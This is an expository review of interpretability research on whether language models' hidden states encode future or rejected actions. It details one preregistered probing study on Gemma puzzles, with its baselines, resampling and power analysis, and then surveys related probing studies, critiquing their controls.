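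Each puzzle gives Gemma-4-31B-it a list of rules and asks it to choose action A or B. In an invented example, A leads through the states kel, mor and tas to a final state worth 9, and B leads through dun, fip and zor to one worth 2, so the model should answer A. The prompt lists each step as a separate rule and never spells out a whole route. Sion tried to predict a state on route B from the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer.

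Sion first chose the final state of the rejected route as the target. Before recording any hidden states, Sion audited 300 pilot puzzles and found that this was always the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A program that only looks for the smallest number would have got every puzzle right, so Sion switched the target to the second state on the rejected route, which is fip in the example.

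The audit also showed that a program could still find this state by starting from the smallest reward and following the rules backwards. Success on the new target might therefore reflect only a backward search.

### The preregistered test

The probe was bilinear, and its candidates were the six intermediate states. The candidate vectors came from the model's input embeddings, so a label had the same vector wherever it appeared. Sion fitted 408 versions with different layers, matrix ranks, penalty strengths and random seeds, and chose the best setting on development data. Sion preregistered the test by fixing the target, the baselines and the criterion for success in advance, then froze the trained probes and opened the test data once.

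The two puzzles in each pair have the same best action but different rejected routes. The score is the share of pairs in which the probe predicts the right state for both puzzles. Two independent guesses among six candidates would both be right 1/36 of the time, or 2.8 per cent.

| Predictor | What it uses | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main probe | Hidden state and label vectors | 2.0 |
| Prompt average | Mean input embedding of the prompt, and label vectors | 0.0 |
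| Shuffled targets | Same as the main probe, but trained on permuted targets | 2.0 |
| Text and choice | Seven features of the text and the model's answer | 19.5 |
| Elimination | Probes for four other states, then a guess between the two left over | About 2.0 |

To pass, the probe had to beat all four baselines, with the 95 per cent interval for each difference entirely above zero. It beat only the prompt average. It got about 6 of the 293 test pairs right, while the text-and-choice baseline got about 57, a difference of −17.4 percentage points (interval −22.0 to −12.9).

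The baseline doesn't trace routes through the graph, so the text or the model's choice must contain usable cues even to the replacement target. A probe that got 10 per cent of pairs right would have looked impressive against the 2.8 per cent expected by chance, but it would have scored only about half as well as the baseline. Sion therefore warns against comparing the probe with chance alone.

The failed test shows that this probe did not beat the baselines. It doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

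### Resampling families instead of rows

The 293 pairs came from only 200 families of puzzle variants. Sion drew 200 families at random with replacement, kept all the pairs in each, and recalculated the difference. Sion repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. *ClusterBootstrap* describes the same procedure for people measured several times, and advises matching the resampling to how the data were collected.

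Resampling single rows would treat every variant as independent evidence. Suppose a test has 100 families of 16 variants, and the probe gets half of the families entirely right and the other half entirely wrong. Treating the 1,600 rows as independent gives a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. The correct figure is 5 points, because the data contain only 100 independent results. Real data usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage.

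Resampling families is reliable only when there are enough of them. In simulations of family data, *Learning Gaussian graphical models from correlated data* found that with 40 families the method produced about one and a half times the intended rate of false positives. With 120 or more, the rate was correct in simple settings but not always in complex ones. Sion's 200 families therefore look adequate, but a later result from only 26 families needs more caution.

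### Finding the rejected state by elimination

The test set was used up, so Sion returned to the development data to find out whether the probe could have succeeded at all. This makes the second stage exploratory. Linear probes read the model's choice from the hidden states with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. But the bilinear probe could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen route, even though that state was written in the prompt.

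The candidate vectors are the likely reason. The labels are arbitrary and the test puzzles use new ones, so the probe had to match the hidden state to the vector of a label absent from its training data. That vector contained nothing about the label's place in the graph. The probes for the other four states reached 80 to 93 per cent accuracy on the training families but only 24 to 31 per cent on new families.

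Sion then replaced each fixed vector with the hidden state at the token where a rule names the candidate as a destination. Accuracy rose to about 96 per cent on the first chosen state and reached 82 per cent on the second state on the rejected route in single puzzles. The probe got about 69 per cent of pairs right in the best setting.

However, the new vectors come from the model's processing of the graph, so they may already contain most of the answer. A decoder given only these vectors and the letter of the chosen action sometimes identified the first state with 100 per cent accuracy. For the rejected state, a control without the last token's hidden state but with as many parameters as the probe got 40.3 per cent of pairs right. A linear control, also without that hidden state, got 57.1 per cent. If Sion had used only the weaker control, the last token's contribution would have looked almost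 17 points larger.

A more basic fault was that a decoder could find the target by elimination. Only two states are two steps along a route: mor on the chosen route and fip on the rejected one. A decoder that has both names and recognises mor as the chosen state can infer that the answer is fip. Sion built a control that predicts the chosen state and then takes the other one. It got 81.8 per cent of pairs right, while the probe got 68.8 per cent.

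This doesn't prove that the model or the probe works by elimination. It means that a high score can't distinguish information about the rejected route from information about the chosen one. If H is the hidden state, C the chosen state, U the rejected state and S the set containing both, then

$$I(H;U \mid C,S) = 0$$

because C and S already determine U. Neither more data nor a better probe can change that. A register study would have the same fault if the later operation were "report the other register" and the probe received the two stored values as its candidates. Anyone who knows the current answer could then work out the later one. Sion had already written a protocol for a confirmatory test of the second design and cancelled it for this reason.

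### Matched puzzles with identical candidate vectors

In the third design, the first state on each route leads to two chains of equal length, one ending in a reward and the other in a dead end. For example, dun might lead to both fip and gan, with the reward at the end of fip's chain. In the matched puzzle, the reward is at the end of gan's chain instead. The best action, the text of the chosen route and the number of times each label appears stay the same. The probe must identify which of fip and gan leads to the reward, and recognising mor no longer helps.

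Sion needed two corrections to stop label counts from giving away the answer. In early versions, the labels on the continuing chain appeared a different number of times from those on the dead end. The problem showed up at the second step and again at the third, and Sion fixed it by adding three states to the dead-end chain.

The order of the rules determines what the candidate vectors can contain. In "late" pairs, the rules that differ come after the tokens where Sion took the vectors for fip and gan, so the vectors should be identical in both puzzles. They matched bit for bit in all 1,000 pairs that Sion checked. The 50 per cent bound therefore applies to any decoder that receives only these vectors and the model's choice. The probe can do reliably better only by using information from the hidden state at the last token. In "early" pairs, the differing rules come first, so the candidate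 vectors can differ too.

### When both answers have to be right

Sion first planned to count a pair as a success only if both answers were right, with the 25 per cent chance level of independent guesses. Let X be 1 if the probe is right in the first puzzle and 0 otherwise, and let X′ be the same for the second. If an uninformed probe is right half the time in each, then

$$P(X=1,\,X'=1) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \mathrm{Cov}(X,X')$$

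The covariance can be anywhere from −¼ to ¼, which gives the following range of chance levels.

| Answers of an uninformed probe | Both right (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in the two puzzles | 25 | 50 |
| Always the same in both | 0 | 50 |
| Always opposite | 50 | 50 |

A probe can easily give opposite answers to the two puzzles in a pair without having useful information. Suppose it picks whichever of fip and gan appears in the earlier of the two altered rules. Exchanging the labels then reverses its answer. If the rule that leads to the reward comes first in half of the pairs, the probe gets both puzzles right in those pairs and both wrong in the rest.

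When Sion simulated uninformed probes with opposite answers, the planned test gave a false positive every time. The test assumed a chance level of 25 per cent, which predicts about 35 successes in 141 pairs, give or take 5, but such a probe gets about 70. The average accuracy is 50 per cent in every row of the table, so Sion switched to that measure before recording any hidden states for the third stage.

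The 1/36 chance level in the first stage also assumes independence. With six candidates, an uninformed probe can get anywhere from 0 to 1/6 of pairs right. Sion treats 1/36 only as a rough guide, and the preregistered criterion doesn't depend on it.

### Flipping the signs of family means

To test the average accuracy, Sion used a sign-flip test. For each family f, let d be its accuracy minus 0.5. If the probe can't tell which puzzle in a pair is which, the correct answers could just as well have been the other way round. Every right answer would then be wrong and every wrong one right, so d would become −d. The researcher gives each of the F families a random sign s, either +1 or −1, and calculates

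$$T = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f d_f$$

Repeating this many times shows how large the average can get by chance. The p-value is the share of sign patterns for which T is at least as large as the observed average.

Suppose there are six families with one pair each, and the probe gets both puzzles right in five families and both wrong in the sixth. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 7 give an average at least as high as the observed one: the pattern with all six positive and the six patterns with exactly one negative. The p-value is 7/64, or about 0.11, so success in five of six families is weaker evidence than it looks. If the probe gives the same answer to both puzzles in a family, that family has d = 0 and its sign doesn't affect the average.

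The test assumes that the units are independent and that their errors are symmetric around zero, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Variants of one puzzle aren't independent, so the test has to flip the signs of the whole family together. *Multi-level block permutation* gives the general form of this rule, in which whole blocks of related observations change sign or place. The intended false-positive rate was 2.5 per cent, and in Sion's simulations the corrected test's rate was 2.46 per cent when the guesses were independent and 2.24 per cent when they were opposite.

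Scores would also not be independent if a researcher trained several probes on overlapping data and pooled their scores, as in cross-validation. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that two common tests that assume independent scores had a false positive rate of about 19 per cent instead of 5. The rate rose to 77 per cent when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. Sion avoided this problem by scoring the probe on families that were not used to train it or choose its layer.

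### What makes a null result informative

In its first run on the third design, the probe identified the rejected continuation in 47.9 per cent of late puzzles. This could mean that the hidden state at the last token had no readable information about the continuation, or that the probe wasn't working. To tell these apart, Sion had set a positive control that required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen route, out of twelve candidates, at least 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 39.9 per cent, so Sion classed the run as inconclusive.

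The choice of layer partly explains the low control score. Sion had chosen the layer by the probe's score on the rejected continuation, but these scores were near chance at every layer, so the choice was close to random. At another layer, the same control reached 75.2 per cent. More training data also raised the control score, from 39.4 per cent with about 218 puzzles to 62.1 with 421 and 75.2 with 852.

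Sion then added 3,000 puzzles to the original 2,000 and divided the resulting 1,000 families into 700 for training, 100 for choosing the layer and 200 for evaluation. This time Sion chose the layer using the positive control, so the choice could not inflate the score for the rejected continuation.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen route, out of twelve | 88.6 | 85.5 to 91.5 |
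| Chosen continuation, out of two | 75.6 | 72.0 to 79.5 |
| Rejected continuation, identical candidate vectors | 52.1 | 48.0 to 55.7 |
| Rejected continuation, candidate vectors can differ | 70.3 | 64.8 to 75.8 |

Both positive controls passed, so the method could evidently find other information. Sion detected no signal for the rejected continuation in late pairs (sign-flip test on 141 families, p = 0.18), and the successful controls make this result more informative than the first run. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of how language models use financial documents, similarly treats a null result for very long documents as meaningful only because the same measurement finds clear effects in shorter ones.

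The controls are an imperfect match, though, because the score of 75.6 per cent for the chosen continuation covers all variants, including ones where the candidate vectors could help. A fairer comparison uses pairs where the vectors for the chosen continuation were also identical. The probe scored 71.2 per cent on these, while controls without the last token's state scored exactly 50. This is good evidence that the probe could read a continuation from the last token. However, it comes from only 26 families that Sion selected after seeing the data, and the interval runs from 59.6 to 82.7 per cent.

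The choice of layer also limits what the null result shows. The best layer for probing the first state on the chosen route may not be the best one for probing the rejected continuation. The model might also store information about the rejected continuation at another token.

In early pairs, the probe identified the rejected continuation 70.3 per cent of the time. The candidate vectors alone gave 44.5 per cent, and the strongest of three controls gave 51.7 per cent. The probe therefore seems to have combined information from the last token and the candidate vectors. Sion ran this comparison after the planned analyses and trained the controls on a mixture of variants, without checking how well they could do on early pairs. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would be another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that this comparison removes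 some false discoveries in probing and makes others look much smaller.

From the scores alone, information about the chosen route appears easier to read than information about the rejected one. In 25 families where Sion could compare the two with identical candidate vectors, the chosen route scored 26 points higher, with an interval from 12 to 40. But Sion controlled the order of the rules only for the rejected route, so the two sets of pairs differ in other ways. Sion presents the asymmetry as a hypothesis for a new study.

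### How small an effect the test could miss

A null result also depends on power, which is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. The late result was 2.1 points above 50 per cent. A one-sided p-value of 0.18 corresponds to about 0.92 standard errors, so the standard error was about 2.3 points. The usual formula, which Kotawala (2026) applies to comparisons between language models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the smallest effect that a test detects 80 per cent of the time:

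$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error}$$

Here this is about 6.4 points. Sion's test would probably have detected a true accuracy of 57 per cent, but it could easily have missed one of 53 per cent.

Sion considered a confirmatory test with 600 new families and estimated its power at about 0.35 if the true accuracy was 52 per cent. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. About 70 per cent of the evaluation families contributed late pairs, so about 423 of the 600 new families would do so, reducing the standard error to 1.3 points. A 2-point effect would then be 1.5 standard errors, and the result would exceed the required 1.96 about a third of the time. Sion decided not to run the test, partly because a null result would have been easy to mistake for a general refutation.

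The estimate depends heavily on the assumed effect. Kotawala distinguishes between planning a study around an effect fixed in advance and using the observed effect to calculate what sample would have been needed. Sion planned around the observed 2 points, which is itself a noisy estimate. If the smallest effect worth finding were 5 points, the same 600 families would give a power of about 0.96. Detecting an effect of 2 points with a power of 0.8 would take roughly 2,100 families, or about 10,500 puzzles. That might still be affordable, since each of Sion's first-stage recordings of 4,800 puzzles cost less than a dollar in computing time.

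### Unused paths in smaller models

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found information in hidden states about paths that a model doesn't take. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with two correct paths and one decoy, none of which share intermediate nodes. They compressed the hidden states from the whole prompt into a single code, gave each path a code as well, and measured the mutual information between the prompt's code and each path's code. On graphs that the standard model solved, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths had four nodes, and 1.45 times as much when they had six.

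This doesn't contradict Sion's result. The unused path in these graphs is as good as the one the model takes, while Sion's rejected route is worse. The codes also summarise every position in the prompt and nearly every layer, whereas Sion's late pairs isolate what one token's hidden state adds. Finally, these models were trained only on path-finding, where tracking every path that reaches the goal may help.

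In the four-node graphs, the prompt's code also contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. Sion's audit could not rule out this kind of process, which would make later states on a route readable even if the model never simulated moving forward along it.

### How far the results reach

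The preprint has a single author, Sion, and all its results come from one model, one kind of two-action puzzle and low-rank bilinear probes. Only the first stage had a confirmatory test. Some third-stage analyses excluded about 27 per cent of the puzzles because the model chose wrongly on them. The first and third stages use different puzzles and different scores, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

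Sion proposes testing the asymmetry properly with strictly comparable pairs for the chosen and rejected routes, the differing rules placed late on both, equivalent positive controls, and a new test set. Neither that study nor the planned tests of whether the model uses such information when it chooses has been run.

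## What probes of future behaviour have found

Sion looked for a path that the model rejects. Most other studies look for something the model later produces, such as a word, the length of its reply or the correctness of its answer. Nearly all report scores above chance. Fewer held the current answer fixed, and fewer still measured how well the visible text predicts the same target, so the scores support claims of very different strength.

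### The token after next

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New" and then "York". A probe on the hidden state at "in" has to predict "York" before the model has written "New".

"Future Lens" tested how well a single hidden state in GPT-J predicts tokens beyond the next one. It used linear probes to predict either the later token directly or the final-layer state that would produce it. It also copied the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J continue from there. The best version of this second method used a prompt of ten trained vectors and correctly predicted the model's second upcoming token more than 48 per cent of the time. A baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens was right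 20.1 per cent of the time.

The higher figure depends on more than the hidden state. In the paper's formula for this method, the researchers append the tokens that GPT-J generates in between, so the model already has "New" in its input when it has to produce "York". The linear probes don't get that token. At layer 14, the probe that predicts the later token directly was right 26.5 per cent of the time when the last token was short and 23.9 per cent when it was longer, or about 25 per cent overall. That is about 5 points above the baseline, compared with 28 for the trained prompt.

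Pal and colleagues drew their examples only from places where GPT-J's next token was correct. The next token still varied between examples, so a probe could detect "New" and predict what usually follows it. The trained prompt's accuracy was 26 per cent when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent when it was above 90 per cent, so much of the success may come from predictable text. However, accuracy on later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer, which suggests that the hidden states carry information beyond the next token. A conditional probe with the next token as its baseline would test this directly.

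### Preparation or reuse

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might hold information about the one after. In "pre-caching", the model computes features because they will help with later predictions, even though they are useless for the current one. In "breadcrumbs", the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to serve later ones. A probe can succeed in either case, so its score can't show which explanation is correct.

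They changed the model's training instead. Let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j the loss at position j. The weights are the same at every position, so the training gradient adds up the effects of each position on its own loss and on all later losses:

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

"Myopic" training removes the second sum, which rewards preparation. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but its training never adjusts those states to help later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model, called the "myopia gap", measures how much preparation helps.

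Wu and colleagues first built a task that demands preparation. The model reads random numbers x, and at each position it has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The efficient solution is to compute the sine of each number as it arrives, although no output needs it yet. With p at 0.3, a small ordinary transformer reached a loss of 0.003 and a myopic one only 1.03, while always answering zero would give 1.26. With p at 0.01, a given sine has a 90 per cent chance of never being needed (0.99 to the tenth power), and the ordinary model still did far better, at 0.096 against 1.10.

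Linear probes could recover sin(10x), where x is the current number, from the ordinary model after its first layer. The probes can't have calculated the sine themselves, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated for these inputs. Few studies of language models can rule out that explanation as clearly.

Ordinary text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch.

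| Model | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Trained only for the present, given an ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |

The myopic model got 94 per cent of the ordinary model's benefit from context. The last row shows that the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the present token by preparing for later ones. At this size, most of the benefit of context therefore comes from reusing what the model computed for earlier predictions.

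The myopia gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that preparation matters more in larger models. But these runs started from checkpoints that had been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from adapting to the new method. The dispute is unresolved for larger models, and the answer probably depends on the task as well as the size.

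For the prefixes P and Q, the value of B is irrelevant to the current answer. Finding B at the last token would therefore be harder to explain as reuse than finding "York" before "New", although attention could also have copied B there incidentally.

### Belief states with the same next token

Small artificial processes allow a more precise test because the researcher knows exactly what an ideal predictor would track. If a process with hidden states generates the text, the ideal predictor's belief state is the probability of each of those states given the tokens so far. This belief state determines the probabilities of everything that can follow. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such processes. According to Silva and colleagues' summary, a transformer trained only on next-token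 prediction encodes the geometry of the belief states linearly.

One of the processes repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A reader might know where a group of three begins and have seen its first bit.

| First bit | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Third bit, if the second is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Like a matched pair, the two belief states give the same next-token prediction but require different responses to the same later token. Shai and colleagues recovered the belief states of this process linearly from the activations of several layers together, but not well from the last layer alone. That makes sense because the last layer only has to supply the next-token probabilities, which are the same for both states.

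This is the best early evidence that next-token training can preserve distinctions that don't show in the next token, though it comes from small models, each trained on only one process. The two rows also differ in a visible bit, so a text baseline that located the start of the group could separate them too. The finding is that the model holds this information in linear form, which the text alone doesn't provide.

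### Properties of the coming reply

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, predicted properties of whole replies rather than single tokens. They recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then let each model write its reply. From those states, they trained networks with one hidden layer to predict six properties of the reply: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal the model introduces into a story, the option it chooses after explaining itself, whether its answer to a hard question is right, and whether it correctly agrees or disagrees with a factual claim.

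The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for the four animals, 20 per cent for the five options and 50 per cent for the last two properties. The probes beat guessing on all four of these properties, and their predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated with the true values. They also worked, less accurately, on a second set of prompts for each task. For example, a probe trained on one collection of maths problems predicted the number of steps on another. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan parts of their replies as soon as they have read the prompt.

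Random guessing is a weak comparison for this claim because the prompt alone can help predict the behaviour. A request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a date, and a maths problem with more quantities tends to need more steps. Less obviously, if a model answers 75 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, a probe that detects the correct option predicts the model's choice at least 75 per cent of the time. That is far above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, even if the probe cannot predict the model's wrong answers. Comparing the probe with a text baseline, or scoring it only on the model's errors, would help to show whether it detects more than the prompt's features or the correct answer.

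Dong and colleagues control better for the current answer. They chose properties that the first token of the reply doesn't determine. In the maths task they also told the model to begin with "Step 1:", which makes the first token nearly the same for every problem. A probe can't predict the number of steps from that token, though the model's probabilities for it may still vary between problems.

They then applied the same probes at later points in the reply. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this pattern as a global plan, followed by a phase of local writing and a final refinement. But the probes were trained at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have fallen only because they fit mid-reply states badly. Training a new probe at each point would show whether the information had weakened or only changed form.

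Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better and still far worse than the probes. The researchers interpret this as a gap between what the hidden states encode and what the model can report. But the estimates came from separate runs with a different prompt, so a model may have been estimating the length of a different answer from the one the researchers measured.

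### Whether the answer will be right

Early warning that a model will fail would be useful, but predicting success is easy to get wrong, as successive versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) show. Kirin probed Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. Each run, or loop, produces its own hidden states. In the main task, the model solves short logic puzzles by deciding whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

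Earlier versions of the study cut the text just before the final-answer line. On 510 new questions, linear probes on the hidden states at that point added 0.095 AUROC (interval 0.038 to 0.157) to a baseline with features such as length and token confidence (the probability the model gives to the tokens it writes). Kirin then found that the model had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut in 871 of 1,557 answers (56 per cent). The probes might have been evaluating a finished answer instead of predicting one, so Kirin withdrew the description "strictly pre-answer".

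A second task, which used school maths problems, had two further faults. Kirin cut the text where the correct number first appeared, if that came before the final-answer line, so the length of the text depended on the label. Many answers counted as wrong had also reached the token limit before they were finished. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6 per cent of answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens 94.2 per cent of the readable answers did.

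The newest version uses the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and keeps only answers that have not stated a conclusion by that point. A linear probe on the averaged hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758 on the logic puzzles, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On its own, this result looks like strong evidence that the hidden states can be used to predict how the reasoning will end.

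Much of the hidden states' predictive power may come from the difficulty of the question. On 1,164 further puzzles with deeper proofs, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the states to this baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the interval included zero. In the older test, on 599 fresh questions, adding proof depth and prompt length to the baseline cut the states' contribution from 0.095 to 0.032.

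Kirin therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points, which puts the result clearly above 50 per cent. The signal was strongest where the incorrect answer would state its conclusion sooner, which suggests that the probe partly detects how soon the model will state a conclusion.

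Even this signal is largely visible in the text. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well as the probe, both across questions and within them. The study therefore supports the claim that early reasoning contains signs of success beyond the difficulty of the question, but not that the hidden states contain more information about success than the text does. The within-question result was also inconclusive on the school maths problems, where the probed model is nearly always right, and on a second checkpoint of that model.

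### A second model as a reader

One way to estimate how much can be predicted from the text alone is to fine-tune a model that reads it. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead used the hidden states of a different language model to predict the distribution of final answers that the original model might still reach from a given point in its reasoning.

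To measure it, they took a solution written by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct and went through it token by token. At each position t they substituted likely alternative tokens w, let the model finish the solution many times from each, and recorded the final answers. The outcome distribution weights each alternative by its probability:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}$$

Here x_{<t} is the text before position t, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after token w. Estimating these distributions takes millions of generated tokens for one solution, so a probe that predicts o_t from a single hidden state would save a lot of computation.

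Zur and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama's hidden states and on those of Gemma-2 2B Instruct, which had processed the same text. Both sets of states reflect that text, but only Llama's come from the computation that will produce the answer.

| Predictor of Llama's final answers | Loss (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
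| Gemma's states, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Llama's states, layer 8 | 0.11 |

A probe on Gemma's states achieves about 89 per cent of the improvement that a probe on Llama's states makes over always guessing the most common answer. Most of what the Llama probe predicts can therefore be predicted from another model's states on the same text. Zur and colleagues take the remaining difference as a sign that Llama's states may carry information about its future behaviour that the text doesn't.

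Ten maths questions are too few to support that conclusion. The probes were also tested on held-out tokens from the same questions. The outcome distribution often stays nearly constant over a stretch of text and then jumps, so a probe can do well on a held-out token by reproducing the distribution at neighbouring tokens. This helps both models' probes, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes both losses lower than they would be on new questions.

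The gap could arise simply because Llama's states summarise the text better than those of Gemma, a smaller model with a different design. Exchanging the roles would test this. If Gemma's states predict Gemma's answers better than Llama's states do, the advantage comes from the model's own processing. If Llama's states predict both models' answers better, they are probably just a better summary of the text.

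### How far ahead

Besides testing for unused paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed the whole prompt into one of 256 codes and the final-layer state at each later token into one of 64. They then measured how much information the prompt's code shares with the code at each later token. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding puzzles, where a good first move depends on what comes after, it stayed high for later nodes. How far a model looks ahead thus depends on the task, which fits the contrast Wu and colleagues found between their sine task and ordinary text.

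Direct probes showed no such pattern. In a larger model trained on the grammar, two-layer networks predicted each later token from the hidden states at every layer and prompt position, but they were clearly better than guessing only for the immediate next token. Other probes, which predicted the later final-layer states, had similar errors at all distances. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call these results inconclusive, and rightly do not treat them as evidence that the information is absent. With prompts of up to 24 tokens, 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per state, each probe took up to about 590,000 numbers as input. A smaller probe on one well-chosen state might do better with the same data.

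They also argue that probe scores are misleading in principle. If a target is always 0, a probe predicts it perfectly from any input, although the input contains no information about it. This is a fair objection to raw accuracy or error, but not to the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined, at least with log loss on a fixed set of answers. That measure subtracts what a predictor achieves without any input, so it is zero for a constant target.

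The codes have a difficulty of their own. Estimating mutual information by counting pairs of codes makes unrelated codes look related. With 256 and 64 codes and N examples, the expected excess is roughly

$$\frac{(256-1)(64-1)}{2N\ln 2} \approx \frac{11{,}600}{N}\ \text{bits}$$

or 0.12 bits for 100,000 examples. The appendix to the paper gives this term a minus sign, but the estimate is never negative, so for unrelated codes the error can only be upwards. A long tail of small values could therefore be partly an artefact. Shuffling the pairing between prompts and later states would show how much.

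The longest-range predictions come from coding agents, models that repeatedly read files, edit code and run tests. Silva and colleagues ran two open models on 1,231 programming tasks and trained linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later. They report above-chance prediction up to roughly 25 steps ahead, a distance they call the "latent programming horizon". These are the approximate best-layer scores for one model, Laguna-XS.2, on two benchmarks.

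| Benchmark | AUROC now | 25 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A program's status changes only when the agent edits it. The median run has about 52 steps and just two edits, and Silva and colleagues carry each label forward until the next edit. A probe that detects only the current status will therefore predict the later one fairly often. Suppose that the status k steps later is simply the current one with probability r, and otherwise a fresh draw that the hidden state can't predict. If the probe's AUROC for the current status is A₀, its AUROC for the later status is

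$$A_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + r\,(A_0 - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

At 25 steps, r would have to be 0.19 on the first benchmark and 0.47 on the second to produce the reported scores. At 50 steps, r would only have to be 0.07 on the first and 0.31 on the second.

These values are plausible. If two edits fell at random among 52 steps, a stretch of 25 steps would contain no edits about 27 per cent of the time. Many edits also leave a failing program failing. The calculation shows that the curves can arise without any information about future edits. It doesn't prove that persistence explains them, because the runs in this analysis were longer than the median and may have had more edits.

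The plateau out to 50 steps supports the same interpretation. A hard task is likely to be failing now and still failing much later, and the hidden state can reflect its difficulty from the start. The transcript may also contain test results that any reader could use to predict the outcome. Silva and colleagues compare the curves with 0.50, which rules out none of these explanations. A better test would compare them with a baseline that uses the true current status, the number of steps since the last edit and features of the task, and would separately score the cases where the status changes. Jin and Rinard's results showed that such a baseline is hard to beat.

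### The present run and changed inputs

Apart from the belief states, these targets all describe how the current run will go if nobody interferes, not how the model would respond if the input changed. If the model only has to report A, a perfect forecast of the run is the same after P and Q, even though the model would respond differently to the addition instruction after each. The model may also respond in the same way to a user's correction in two runs with different chances of success.

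Measuring the outcome distribution of Zur and colleagues involves changing tokens, but the distribution averages over those changes, so it isn't an exception. For example, if the next word could be "profit" or "loss" with equal probability, the outcomes that follow each word get equal weight.

| | Chance of answer A after "profit" | Chance of answer A after "loss" | Outcome distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
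| Point 1 | 1 | 0 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |
| Point 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |

The next word determines the answer at point 1 but has no effect on it at point 2. A probe that predicts the outcome distribution perfectly gives the same output for both points. To predict how changing the next word would affect the outcome, the probe would have to learn the separate distributions o_{t,w} for each word w, with w as an input. The sampling procedure already produces these distributions, so a researcher could train such a probe without generating more text.

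A forecast of the present run needs one label for each state, while a response signature needs a label for each combination of state and operation. The forecast is enough for stopping a failing run early, and for that purpose it may not matter whether it relies on the difficulty of the question. Predicting what the model will do after a new instruction requires its responses to changed inputs, which even an accurate forecast doesn't provide.

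The table lists the strongest conclusion that each study's controls allow.

| Study and target | Control for current answer and text | Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues: token after next | Next token correct but not fixed; counts of adjacent tokens | About 25% for a linear probe at layer 14, against 20.1% | One state helps to predict later tokens, perhaps through the next one |
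| Wu and colleagues: preparation for later tokens | Training with and without rewards for preparation | Loss 3.28 against 3.40 in GPT-2; a large gap on the sine task | Models can learn to prepare; small models do little of it on ordinary text |
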